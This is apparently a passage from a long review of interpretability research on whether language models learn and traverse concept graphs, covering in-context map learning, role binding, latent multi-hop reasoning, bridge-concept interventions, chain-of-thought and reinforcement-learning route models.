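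### Learning the shape of a whole graph

Each linear map or function vector concerns a single relation. In two other experiments, researchers gave a model a whole graph in small pieces and looked for signs that it had learned the overall shape.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They then listed the words along a random walk that moved to a neighbouring word at each step. They gave the model Llama-3.1-8B only this list, without the grid, and kept its weights fixed. The model's task was to continue the list with a grid neighbour of the last word.

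After a long enough walk, the model did this well, and its activations had changed. Park and colleagues averaged the recent activations for each word and projected them onto the two dimensions in which they varied most. At first the words were arranged roughly by their ordinary meanings, but in a long context they formed a recognisable, if uneven, grid. To measure the change, the researchers added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words, a sum called Dirichlet energy. For example, if three words in a row, apple–car–bird, have activations at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the activations for "car" and "bird" raises it to 4 + 1 = 5. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly.

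A model could do this task without learning any grid. It could search the walk for an earlier occurrence of "apple" and copy a word that came next to it, which requires only stored pairs. Park and colleagues calculated how fast such a model would improve. In a graph of n words, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in a context of length l is about

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

With 50 words, that is 64% after 50 tokens and 98% after 200. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then suddenly faster, which didn't match this curve or that of a copier that needs to see each word twice. This rules out two simple kinds of copying but not every kind. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on a six-by-six grid, with test walks designed to separate copying from knowledge of the grid, and concluded that the model was not relying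 on copying alone.

It is still unclear whether the model uses the grid found in its activations. Attention brings in information from nearby tokens, so each word's activation may pick up traces of its neighbours, and a grid could appear in the plot as a by-product. Park and colleagues did find, in a preliminary test, that changing activations along the plotted dimensions affected the model's accuracy. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models have difficulty using such representations, which suggests that they are not very reusable. One of its tests asked models to use the graph after a gap of several tokens instead of simply continuing the walk.

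A new map also leaves the old one in place. When the words were days of the week arranged in a scrambled ring, the usual order from Monday to Sunday still dominated the activations. The scrambled ring appeared in the next two dimensions, and the model followed it when given enough context.

In the grid experiment, the graph was in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained new models to store a graph in their weights. The graph had a hub and many separate arms of equal length. Most training examples were single edges, in which the model was given one node and had to name a node next to it. The training data included each edge in both directions to avoid the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other.

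A model was given the tip of an arm and had to name the path from the hub to that tip. The first node is the hard part, because hundreds or thousands of arms may leave the hub and only one leads to the right tip. A model that had stored only pairs of neighbouring nodes would have to trace the path back from the tip to the hub, one node at a time, before writing anything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this should be extremely hard to learn, and exponentially harder as the arm gets longer. They trained models on the first step for 75% of the arms and tested them on the rest, for which the models had seen only single edges. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and arms of six to ten hops, accuracy on the unseen arms reached 100% in the best cases.

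The explanation is that a model can store an edge in two ways. In a look-up table, each node has an arbitrary list of numbers, and a separate table of weights records which lists go together. The lists for two nodes on the same arm are then no more alike than those for any other two nodes. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, the lists themselves contain the information, and nodes on the same arm have similar lists. The model can then find the first node in a single step by choosing the hub's neighbour whose list is most similar to the tip's.

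To separate the two, the researchers trained a model only on single edges. The tip and the first node of an arm never occurred together in training, so a stored pair can't explain why their lists of numbers became more alike than those of nodes on different arms. The researchers also froze the lists at random values, which forces a model to use a table. Small models could still memorise the edges with frozen lists, but a model trained this way failed to learn the path task.

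Part of the reason is mathematical. The graph can be written as a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbours. Multiplying the table by itself gives non-zero entries for nodes two hops apart, and further multiplications do the same for more distant nodes. The strongest patterns in the original table also dominate after many multiplications, so a model that mostly stores those patterns also learns about distant nodes. Nobody knows why models end up storing mostly those patterns, though. In small graphs, a look-up table took two steps of training, compared with about a hundred for the geometric memory, and needed at most about twice as much space.

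These experiments show that models can learn more than the pairs they saw, as a concept graph requires. But both graphs, the grid and the starfish, have only one kind of edge, "next to", so the results show only that the models learned a good map of closeness. Hinton's much smaller network had to distinguish twelve relations, including aunt and niece. Geometric memory is also only approximate, and it could produce false associations between things that merely ended up near each other.

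### Who deceived whom

Representing an event also requires binding each concept to its role, since "Ann deceived Bo" and "Bo deceived Ann" contain the same three concepts in different roles. Neither plain associations nor adding the concepts' vectors can tell the two apart. If Ann is (1, 2) and Bo is (3, 4), their sum is (4, 6) whoever did the deceiving. A model could have separate features for "Ann as deceiver" and "Ann as deceived", but it would need a new pair for each person, and what it had learned about other deceivers wouldn't apply to a new one.

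Paul Smolensky, who is also an author of *The Emergent Symbolic Structure*, published a solution in 1990. Smolensky's scheme treats Ann and Bo as fillers and treats "deceiver" and "deceived" as roles, and gives each role its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role, an operation called the tensor product. With (1, 0) for the deceiver and (0, 1) for the deceived, Ann as deceiver becomes (1×1, 1×0, 2×1, 2×0), or (1, 0, 2, 0). Then we add up the bound pairs:

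| | "Ann deceived Bo" | "Bo deceived Ann" |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 4, 0) |
| Deceived | (0, 3, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 0, 2) |
| Sum | (1, 3, 2, 4) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |

The sums now differ, and we can recover the deceiver by reading the first and third numbers. Recovery is also possible when the roles are less simple. If the deceiver is (1, 1) and the deceived is (1, −1), "Ann deceived Bo" becomes (4, −2, 6, −2), in which neither name is visible. But adding the first two numbers and halving the result gives 1, and doing the same with the last two gives 2, which together are Ann. Subtracting instead of adding gives 3 and 4, which are Bo. A network's activations could contain structure like this even though they look like noise to us.

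One disadvantage is size. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), which illustrates the method with "Mary gave the book to John", points out that the products are much larger than the lists that go into them. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow the sum to pass through a linear map that squeezes it into the size of an ordinary activation, so the full formula is

W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler, each r is a role and ⊗ is the tensor product.

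Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a trained network's activations fit this formula. The researchers guess which fillers and roles matter for a task, then adjust the numbers in f, r, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activations. They then replace the activations with the formula's output and let the network finish the task. If it still gets the right answers, the formula has captured what the network needs to do the task.

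The formula can fail this test if the roles are poorly chosen. In small networks trained to reverse a list of letters, it preserved at least 99.98% of the answers when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. It did poorly when the role was the position counted only from the front. It did even worse when every letter had the same role, as expected, because that discards the order of the letters. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, also did worse than the successful one, which had 21, so the formula doesn't succeed merely by having more numbers to adjust.

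McCoy and colleagues then applied DISCOVER to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on four kinds of task: working out arithmetic expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, drawing conclusions from syllogisms, predicting what a short program would return, and rewriting sentences in three different ways. They replaced the activations for nearly all of the problem at every layer, leaving only the instructions and fixed wording unchanged. In the best scheme, each token's activation contained that token and all the earlier ones, bound to roles such as "adjective describing the subject". With that scheme, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

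That result shows that the formula contains enough information, but not that each part does what its label says, so the researchers edited single parts. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part that represents "polite" as the object's adjective and added the part that represents it as the subject's. The model then rewrote the sentence as if the economists had been polite. Edits of this kind worked in 98% of cases. Changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing the activations for a single word was usually enough to swap it for another, but moving a word to a new role usually required changes to the activations for many other words too. The structure of a sentence therefore seems to be spread across the activations for many of its words.

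The researchers also checked whether the model was using a separate feature for each pairing of a word with a role, such as "Ann as deceiver". They left some pairs out when they fitted the formula, then tested it on those pairs. For example, they might fit it on sentences where a word was only ever the object, then test it on sentences where that word was the subject. If the model had a separate feature for each pair, the formula would do no better than chance on these tests. It did much better than chance in every task except arithmetic.

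This is the best evidence so far that a language model keeps track of who did what to whom, but it has limitations. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves, and a formula could fit the activations even if its roles were richer than the model's own. They studied the structure of the activations, not how the model produces it. They also don't think the model is a precise symbol system, partly because the edits failed about one time in ten. The roles were positions in a sentence, a sum or a program, but a lesson about deceivers has to apply to both "Ann deceived Bo" and "Bo was deceived by Ann", which have different subjects but the same deceiver. In a separate test on seven models, the activation at a sentence's final full stop fitted a scheme based on word order better than one based on grammar.

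Binding also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a new thing in a familiar role. McCoy and colleagues left pairs out of the formula's training, but not out of the language model's. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They explain this with word2vec, which stores one list of numbers per word. If "queen" had never appeared in its training texts, king − man + woman would still give the right position for the word, but training would not have placed "queen" there.

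## Does a model move from concept to concept before it answers?

If claim 3 is right and models reason by moving along relations, a model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should represent Texas before it answers Austin, even though the sentence doesn't mention Texas. Researchers call Texas the bridge. When the model answers without a chain of thought, both hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, have to happen inside a forward pass.

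A right answer doesn't prove that a model moved from concept to concept. "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in many texts, and a model that had stored the pair could answer in one step. To rule this out, researchers can ask questions that are unlikely to have such a shortcut, or they can look inside the model for the intermediate concept, in this case Texas.

### Questions without shortcuts

One test question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States simply because it associates the actress with that country. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

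In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) made shortcuts unlikely by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Each type of question had many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also tried to avoid trivial hops. "The 17th US president" is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question about that president's birthday needs only one real step.

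| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised the score.

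Memorised pairs can't easily explain these results, which show a large improvement since GPT-4. The results also show that a model can know two facts and still fail to chain them. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt added after each question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The numbers contain no information about the question, but the model runs all its layers on each one, so it can do more computation. This doesn't allow a longer chain of steps, because any route from the question to the answer still goes through the layers only once. The extra computation may let the model try several look-ups in parallel.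 If so, answering is less like following a single path than the word "hop" suggests.

### Tracing the Dallas example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the Texas step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used an attribution graph, which maps how the model gets from a particular prompt to its output.

To make one, the researchers first train a replacement model, an imitation of Haiku that is easier to interpret. It uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. On any prompt, the imitation's activations differ somewhat from Haiku's, so the researchers fill each gap with an "error node", which supplies the missing numbers but has no interpretation. They record which earlier tokens Haiku's attention drew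 on for the prompt and treat that pattern as fixed, rather than training the replacement model to imitate attention.

The nodes of the graph are the features that are active on the prompt, and each edge measures how much one node influences a later one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Texas feature has a strength of 4 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to a later feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them has a strength of 2. A full graph has too many edges to read, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. They then group related features by hand, so that several features about Texas become a single node.

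In the Dallas graph, one path goes from Dallas to Texas, and another goes from "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. They meet at features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of the shortcut, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while those for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model completed the Dallas prompt with "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer.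 The researchers had chosen their feature labels and groups before they measured any effects.

This is good evidence for the bridge, but an attribution graph isn't a concept graph. A concept graph would have an edge labeled "capital of" from Texas to Austin. In the attribution graph, "capital" is a node, and the edges have strengths but no labels. What the model does is closer to combining two signals, one for the state and one for the kind of answer it needs, than to following a relation from Texas. Hinton's family-tree network did much the same when it combined a pattern for Colin with a pattern for "aunt".

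Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge serious limits to the method. It gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, they explain only a small part of what the model does. The method takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can't show why the model attended to "Dallas". The method also holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the intervention results in advance. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the final output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

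Each graph also covers only one prompt. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same shape, which suggests a common procedure, but a mind that reasons with a concept graph would use one graph for both. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to find a single graph for a whole set of questions. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights and is tiny by current standards. For each of three sets of reasoning questions, they averaged the model's activations over each prompt at one middle layer and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features. They kept the 64 features that were active most often and looked for a table of weights W such that

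C ≈ CW,

where each row of C lists the strengths of the 64 features on one question. In other words, they predicted each feature from the others. A penalty kept most of the weights near zero, and another discouraged loops. The three graphs had between 226 and 260 edges.

To score a graph, researchers removed a well-connected feature, measured how much its neighbours changed, and divided this by the change after removing a random feature. The average score was 5.65. Choosing features by how much their strength varied gave 3.38, choosing them by strength alone gave 2.48, and choosing them at random gave 1.03.

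Those scores reveal very little about how GPT-2 reasons, because the researchers calculated the changes with W and never altered GPT-2's own activations. Well-connected features in a graph will naturally have large effects when those effects are calculated from the same graph. Random features often had no outgoing edges, which raised the ratios further. All the activations came from a single layer and were averaged over the prompt, so the data can't show one concept leading to the next during the computation. An edge might only mean that two topics tend to occur in the same questions. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, including the single layer, the small model and the use of a linear formula for a highly nonlinear process.

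### Changing the bridge

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the bridge in many questions and check whether the answer changes to match. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave the open model Gemma-2-27B lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," to continue. Each pair is a city and its country's capital, and the prompt never names the countries. With 20 examples, the model was usually right.

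The researchers then took activations from a prompt that paired universities with telephone codes and copied them into the prompt about capitals. When the university was in Canada, copying the output of just two attention heads was often enough to make the model favour Ottawa. In one version of the experiment, the capital of the other prompt's country became the model's first choice more than 40% of the time and reached its top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the change, that capital had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Since the other prompt asked for a telephone code, the heads apparently passed on the country itself rather than its telephone code, in a form that the model could use for either question. A version of Gemma with 2 billion weights had only a weak and noisy form of this mechanism and was much less accurate.

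Gurnee and colleagues tested bridges in larger models with their J-lens. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They calculated these directions by averaging the effects of tiny changes to the activations over a thousand prompts. Hernandez and colleagues used a similar method for single relations, with eight examples.

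One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation alone. If the activation is h, the two directions are the columns of V, and c lists their two strengths, the new activation is

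h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two numbers in c. Suppose that an activation is (3, 0.5, 2), with "spider" as the first number and "ant" as the second. Then c is (3, 0.5), the swap adds (−2.5, 2.5, 0), and the result is (0.5, 3, 2). After a swap like this, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new bridge 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

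The model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. They checked this because the direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8", so that swapping the animals would also swap the answers. In Opus 4.5, they also read the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, with 21 coming to the top of the lens first, then 42, and finally 49.

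Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to reproduce these results in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and describes the attempt in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Swapping the bridge worked to some extent, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris. A model might get from champagne to Paris without a second hop by adding a general "Frenchness" to a direction for capital cities. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, given the difference in timing, but it is a real alternative explanation for easy facts. The arithmetic result didn't reproduce, which Nanda says could be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

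If concepts are nodes, one node should also serve many relations. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the concept "France" with "China" in the same way across different questions. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the lens had found little of the original concept before the swap, perhaps because the model represents it in a way that doesn't match a single word.

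Much of what a model does doesn't seem to need these concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, they removed the ten strongest lens directions for every token across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. So models may move from concept to concept for some tasks but not others.

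The lens also can't show how the model connects "spider", "legs" and "eight", only that all three are present. Gurnee and colleagues say that treating these concepts as a loose collection may miss further structure.

### When the answer comes before the bridge

If a model takes one hop at a time, each bridge concept should appear in an earlier layer than the concepts that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with up to four hops. At every layer, they copied an activation from a question into a blank space in another prompt and had the model write out what the activation seemed to represent. This let them estimate the first layer at which each concept became readable.

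In two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B, an open model, showed the expected order, with the bridge first becoming readable around layer 5 on average and the answer around layer 10. But a strict hop-by-hop process can't explain the results for four-hop questions, where the final answer became readable around layer 4, before even the first bridge, which appeared between layers 5 and 6.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts that might be relevant, and later attention layers select the ones needed to answer the question. Nanda describes the recall of single facts in a similar way. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other associations before the question appears, and only later selects the sport. This is closer to Collins and Loftus's spreading activation than to a walk along one path.

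A simpler explanation is that some of the early answers are guesses. If a question ends by asking for a continent, a model can arrive at "Europe" without working out any of the steps. Liu and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got right, which would include lucky guesses. Their questions also seem to have been easy to guess. Among the four-hop questions for which Llama 3 8B knew all the separate facts, it answered 41% correctly, the same share as for three hops, while Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, was near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues say that early recall can act like an intuition about the answer, with stronger effects in weaker models and on questions with more hops. Their result is therefore evidence that models don't generally get such questions right by reasoning hop by hop, but it doesn't rule out that kind of reasoning on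 questions where intuition fails.

### Why one stored fact may not be enough

In an ordinary graph, the edge from Texas to Austin can be used at any point in a path. A language model may be able to use a stored fact only at certain points, because each layer has its own weights and runs only once per token. Suppose a model stores the capital of Texas in layer 10. That layer can supply Austin if the question mentions Texas. But if the question mentions Dallas and the model doesn't reach Texas until layer 15, layer 10 has already run, so the model needs another copy of the fact in a later layer. A network that ran the same layers repeatedly would not have this problem.

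Wang and colleagues gave this explanation in their 2024 work on "grokked" transformers. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and grokking is a sudden improvement long after a network has memorised its training data. Their networks eventually learned to combine made-up facts in this way, but failed on facts that had never been part of a two-hop example in training. Nothing in training caused the networks to store those facts in the later layers, where the second hop takes place. The same year, Biran and colleagues tested a related idea in *Hopping Too Late*. They copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to use a bridge it had found too late. This improved its answers to multi-hop questions.

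Greenblatt's tests of arithmetic fit this account. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, it got 85.7% of the sums right. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it got only 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. Both models can surely name an element from its atomic number, so they probably finished the sum too late to look up the element. Opus 4.5 did far better when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, answering all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly. A model can use a table in its prompt at any layer, but it can use a fact in its weights only at the layers that store it. The tables also made each hop much easier by reducing it to matching text.

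Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled which facts a model had seen together. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and a university. Small models trained on biographies of these people recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy, but when asked for the birthday of someone's friend, they answered correctly about 1% of the time.

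The researchers then added two-hop sentences about one group of people to the training data. Accuracy on two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine versions of the experiment, although the relations were the same. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at that level for both groups. The 76% may partly reflect memorization, since the added sentences gave two-hop facts about the same people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

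The storage problem could also explain the failures, because a model that had learned a general procedure for the second hop would still fail on people whose birthdays it had stored only in the early layers. This would also explain why added sentences that named the friend didn't help on their own. Once the name is in the text, the model can look up the birthday in its early layers and doesn't need a later copy. Either way, these models knew "friend" and "birthday" as relations but couldn't chain them for new people. Larger models also have trouble combining invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found with GPT-4o, though they can sometimes combine one invented fact with one they already knew.

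Ordinary text presumably gives a model many chances to use well-known facts in both positions, but the model may need a great deal of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared models trained from scratch on general text. All scored at least 99.1% on a simple question about a person's year of birth, but most scored near chance on a two-hop version. Only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

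Writing down the bridge avoids the storage problem. Once the word "Texas" is in the text, the model can process it from the first layer, so it needs only the early copy of the fact. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions from Sonnet 4.5, its scores on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working than if it had to answer at once.

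## Is written step-by-step reasoning a path through a graph?

When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the capital, it puts the first hop into the text. Both facts were already in the weights, so it isn't obvious why writing one down should help, beyond getting around the storage problem. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, found another reason in the training data. Most texts cover a few closely connected topics. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France rarely describes the climate of Paris. A model may therefore have seen Paris mentioned with France and with its climate, without ever having seen France and that climate together.

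Suppose that some texts report heavy rain and floods, and others report floods and whether a bridge is closed, but none mentions both the rain and the bridge. From the first group, a model can learn that heavy rain brings a flood 90% of the time. From the second, it can learn that the bridge is closed in 80% of floods and on 10% of other days. If rain affects the bridge only through flooding, then

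P(closed | rain) = P(closed | flood) × P(flood | rain) + P(closed | no flood) × P(no flood | rain)
= 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that answers at once has no data on rain and bridges together, so it might fall back on how often the bridge is closed in general. If heavy rain falls on 10% of days and 5% of the other days have floods, the bridge is closed on 19% of days. If the model first writes "flood" or "no flood" for a day of heavy rain, choosing each with the probability it assigns to it, and then gives the state of the bridge, it will answer "closed" 73% of the time.

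Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce this kind of error for an idealised learner that has seen only neighbouring variables in a chain. They also trained small language models from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. Each training text listed the values of a few variables that were close together in the network of influences. Some strongly related pairs of variables never appeared together in a text, and the researchers later asked the models to estimate the probability of one variable's value given the other's. The models' estimates were much better if they could first write values for other variables of their choosing.

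In the controls, writing steps gave little advantage to models whose training texts listed nearly all the variables at once. It also did not help when the texts grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the models had no reliable local relations to chain together. Making a model write irrelevant variables first did not help either.

This is good evidence that written steps can connect things that a model has only learned about separately. The steps didn't always form a direct path, though. The models often listed many variables before reaching the one in question, and the length of the list made little difference to accuracy. About 30% of the time, they left out some variables needed to capture the full influence, with almost no loss of accuracy. The edges in these worlds also represented only influences between numbered variables, not named relations such as "capital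 of".

### Adding up many paths

A model may know several routes between two concepts. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, proposed that it combines them. (They are not the group that studied grokking.) On their hypothesis, training texts are like random walks over a graph of concepts, and a model draws a new conclusion by adding up the paths that lead to it. For a question about relation r, each possible answer gets a score:

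S(answer | start, r) = sum over all rules h of w(r, h) × P(answer | start, h).

A rule h is a sequence of relations, such as "neighbour of" followed by "located in". P is the chance that a random walk from the starting point follows that sequence and ends at the answer. w is the rule's weight when the question is about r. A final step turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a graph records a country's three neighbours, two in Europe and one in Asia, but not the country's own continent. Each neighbour has four outgoing edges, one of which is "located in". A random walk has a 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 chance of following each path from the country through a neighbour to that neighbour's continent, so this rule gives Europe 2/12 and Asia 1/12. If the rule has a weight of 6, it adds 1 to Europe's score and 0.5 to Asia's.

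The weights address the weakness in Quillian's scheme that only some relations can be chained. "Mother of" followed by "mother of" can have a weight of zero for questions about mothers and a high weight for questions about grandmothers.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on random walks over five knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts in the form thing, relation, thing. They gave every thing and relation its own invented token, so the models couldn't get clues from names. The models were much better at supplying missing facts after training on walks of up to five steps than after training on single facts. For the two smallest graphs, the researchers also compared the models' probabilities with the formula's. The match was closer when the rules had different weights than when all the weights were equal.

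The model was more accurate than the formula on the more complex of those two graphs, which had 49 relations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to weigh a rule partly by the starting point, which the formula can't do. So the formula at best approximates what the model does, and a quite different computation could produce similar probabilities. The researchers call path aggregation "one (of many) valid ways" to explain how models gain the ability to reason.

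Mathematics problems don't come with a graph, so the researchers built one. For each step of a worked solution, they averaged a model's activations over the solution up to that step. They then grouped similar averages into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a node. Where two solutions shared a node, the researchers could switch from one to the other, and they trained models on these mixed solutions before training them on the original ones. For Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 37.1% to 41.2%. Over five sets of problems, not all of them mathematical, the average gain was between two and three percentage points for each of four models. Steps from different problems are apparently interchangeable to some degree. But when the researchers doubled the amount of training on mixed solutions for a smaller Llama, its average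 score on mathematics fell slightly below that of a model with no such training.

### Training that prunes the network

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a change to the routes through a network. They call their model the Concept Network model, or CoNet.

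Their nodes are stretches of text. Once a model has begun a familiar phrase, it can often predict each of the next tokens with almost complete certainty. Cai and colleagues call such a run of tokens a concept, which is a loose use of the word, since "it follows that" could qualify. The model has a real choice only where one run ends and another begins. If θ(i, j) is the strength of the edge from node i to node j, the probability of taking that edge is

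θ(i, j) / (sum of the strengths of all edges from i).

With five edges of strength 0.2, each has a probability of 20%. If training raises one of them to 0.8, its probability becomes 0.8/1.6, or 50%. Small differences in reliability compound over a long route. A walker that must take seven particular edges in a row, each with a probability of 20%, succeeds about once in 78,000 attempts. It succeeds 70% of the time if each edge has a probability of 95%, and 93% of the time if each has a probability of 99%.

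Cai and colleagues simulated this without a neural network. They used a random graph of 8,000 nodes with five neighbours each, and rewarded walks that got from a question node to an answer node within 200 steps. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then steeply, and walk lengths varied most during the steep rise. A language model with 7 billion weights, trained on a single seven-digit sum in base 7, had a similarly steep rise in accuracy. Its accuracy on new sums peaked at about 7% around the time of that rise, then fell as training continued on the sum it had already learned.

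*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, defines a node differently. Two unfinished texts belong to the same node if the model would continue them in nearly the same way through to the end. In this account, reinforcement learning starts with a dense network in which every node has many plausible exits. If two problems pass through the same node and need the same exit, training strengthens it for both, and their routes merge. If they need different exits, the one with a slight lead grows stronger until the other problem loses its route. Eventually, many starting points feed into a few reliable routes, a structure Hu and colleagues call an inverse tree.

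The version with no neural network reproduced several things that happened when they trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights:

- The reward rose quickly, then slowly.
- Correct answers became shorter at first and later longer.
- Some problems went from solved to unsolved as training continued.
- A period of training on written-out solutions caused a sudden loss of ability, which returned soon after reinforcement learning resumed.

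So a sparse network, probabilities that all problems share, and a reward at the end are enough to produce these patterns, without attention, layers or even language. This doesn't show that the language model contains such a network, because other processes can produce the same curves. Hu and colleagues say that a fast rise in reward followed by a slow one is common in optimisation, and that the shapes of their curves depend on the starting conditions. They could list and count the nodes only in a tiny model with about 14,000 weights that solved a sliding puzzle, because a real language model has far too many states.

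In the simple version, the walker's next step also stops depending on the question once it leaves the question node. If two problems reach the same node but need different next steps, making one step more likely makes the other less likely. A language model still has the question in its prompt, so it can treat the two cases differently. Under the new definition, they would then be separate nodes, each with its own next step.

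The strongest evidence from the language model itself is about the timing of training. CoNet suggested that briefly training the model on its own correct solutions should help if done when competition between routes was greatest. It did help, mainly when the model had many attempts at each problem, while the same training done later did harm. Another possible explanation is that models are easier to redirect earlier in training.

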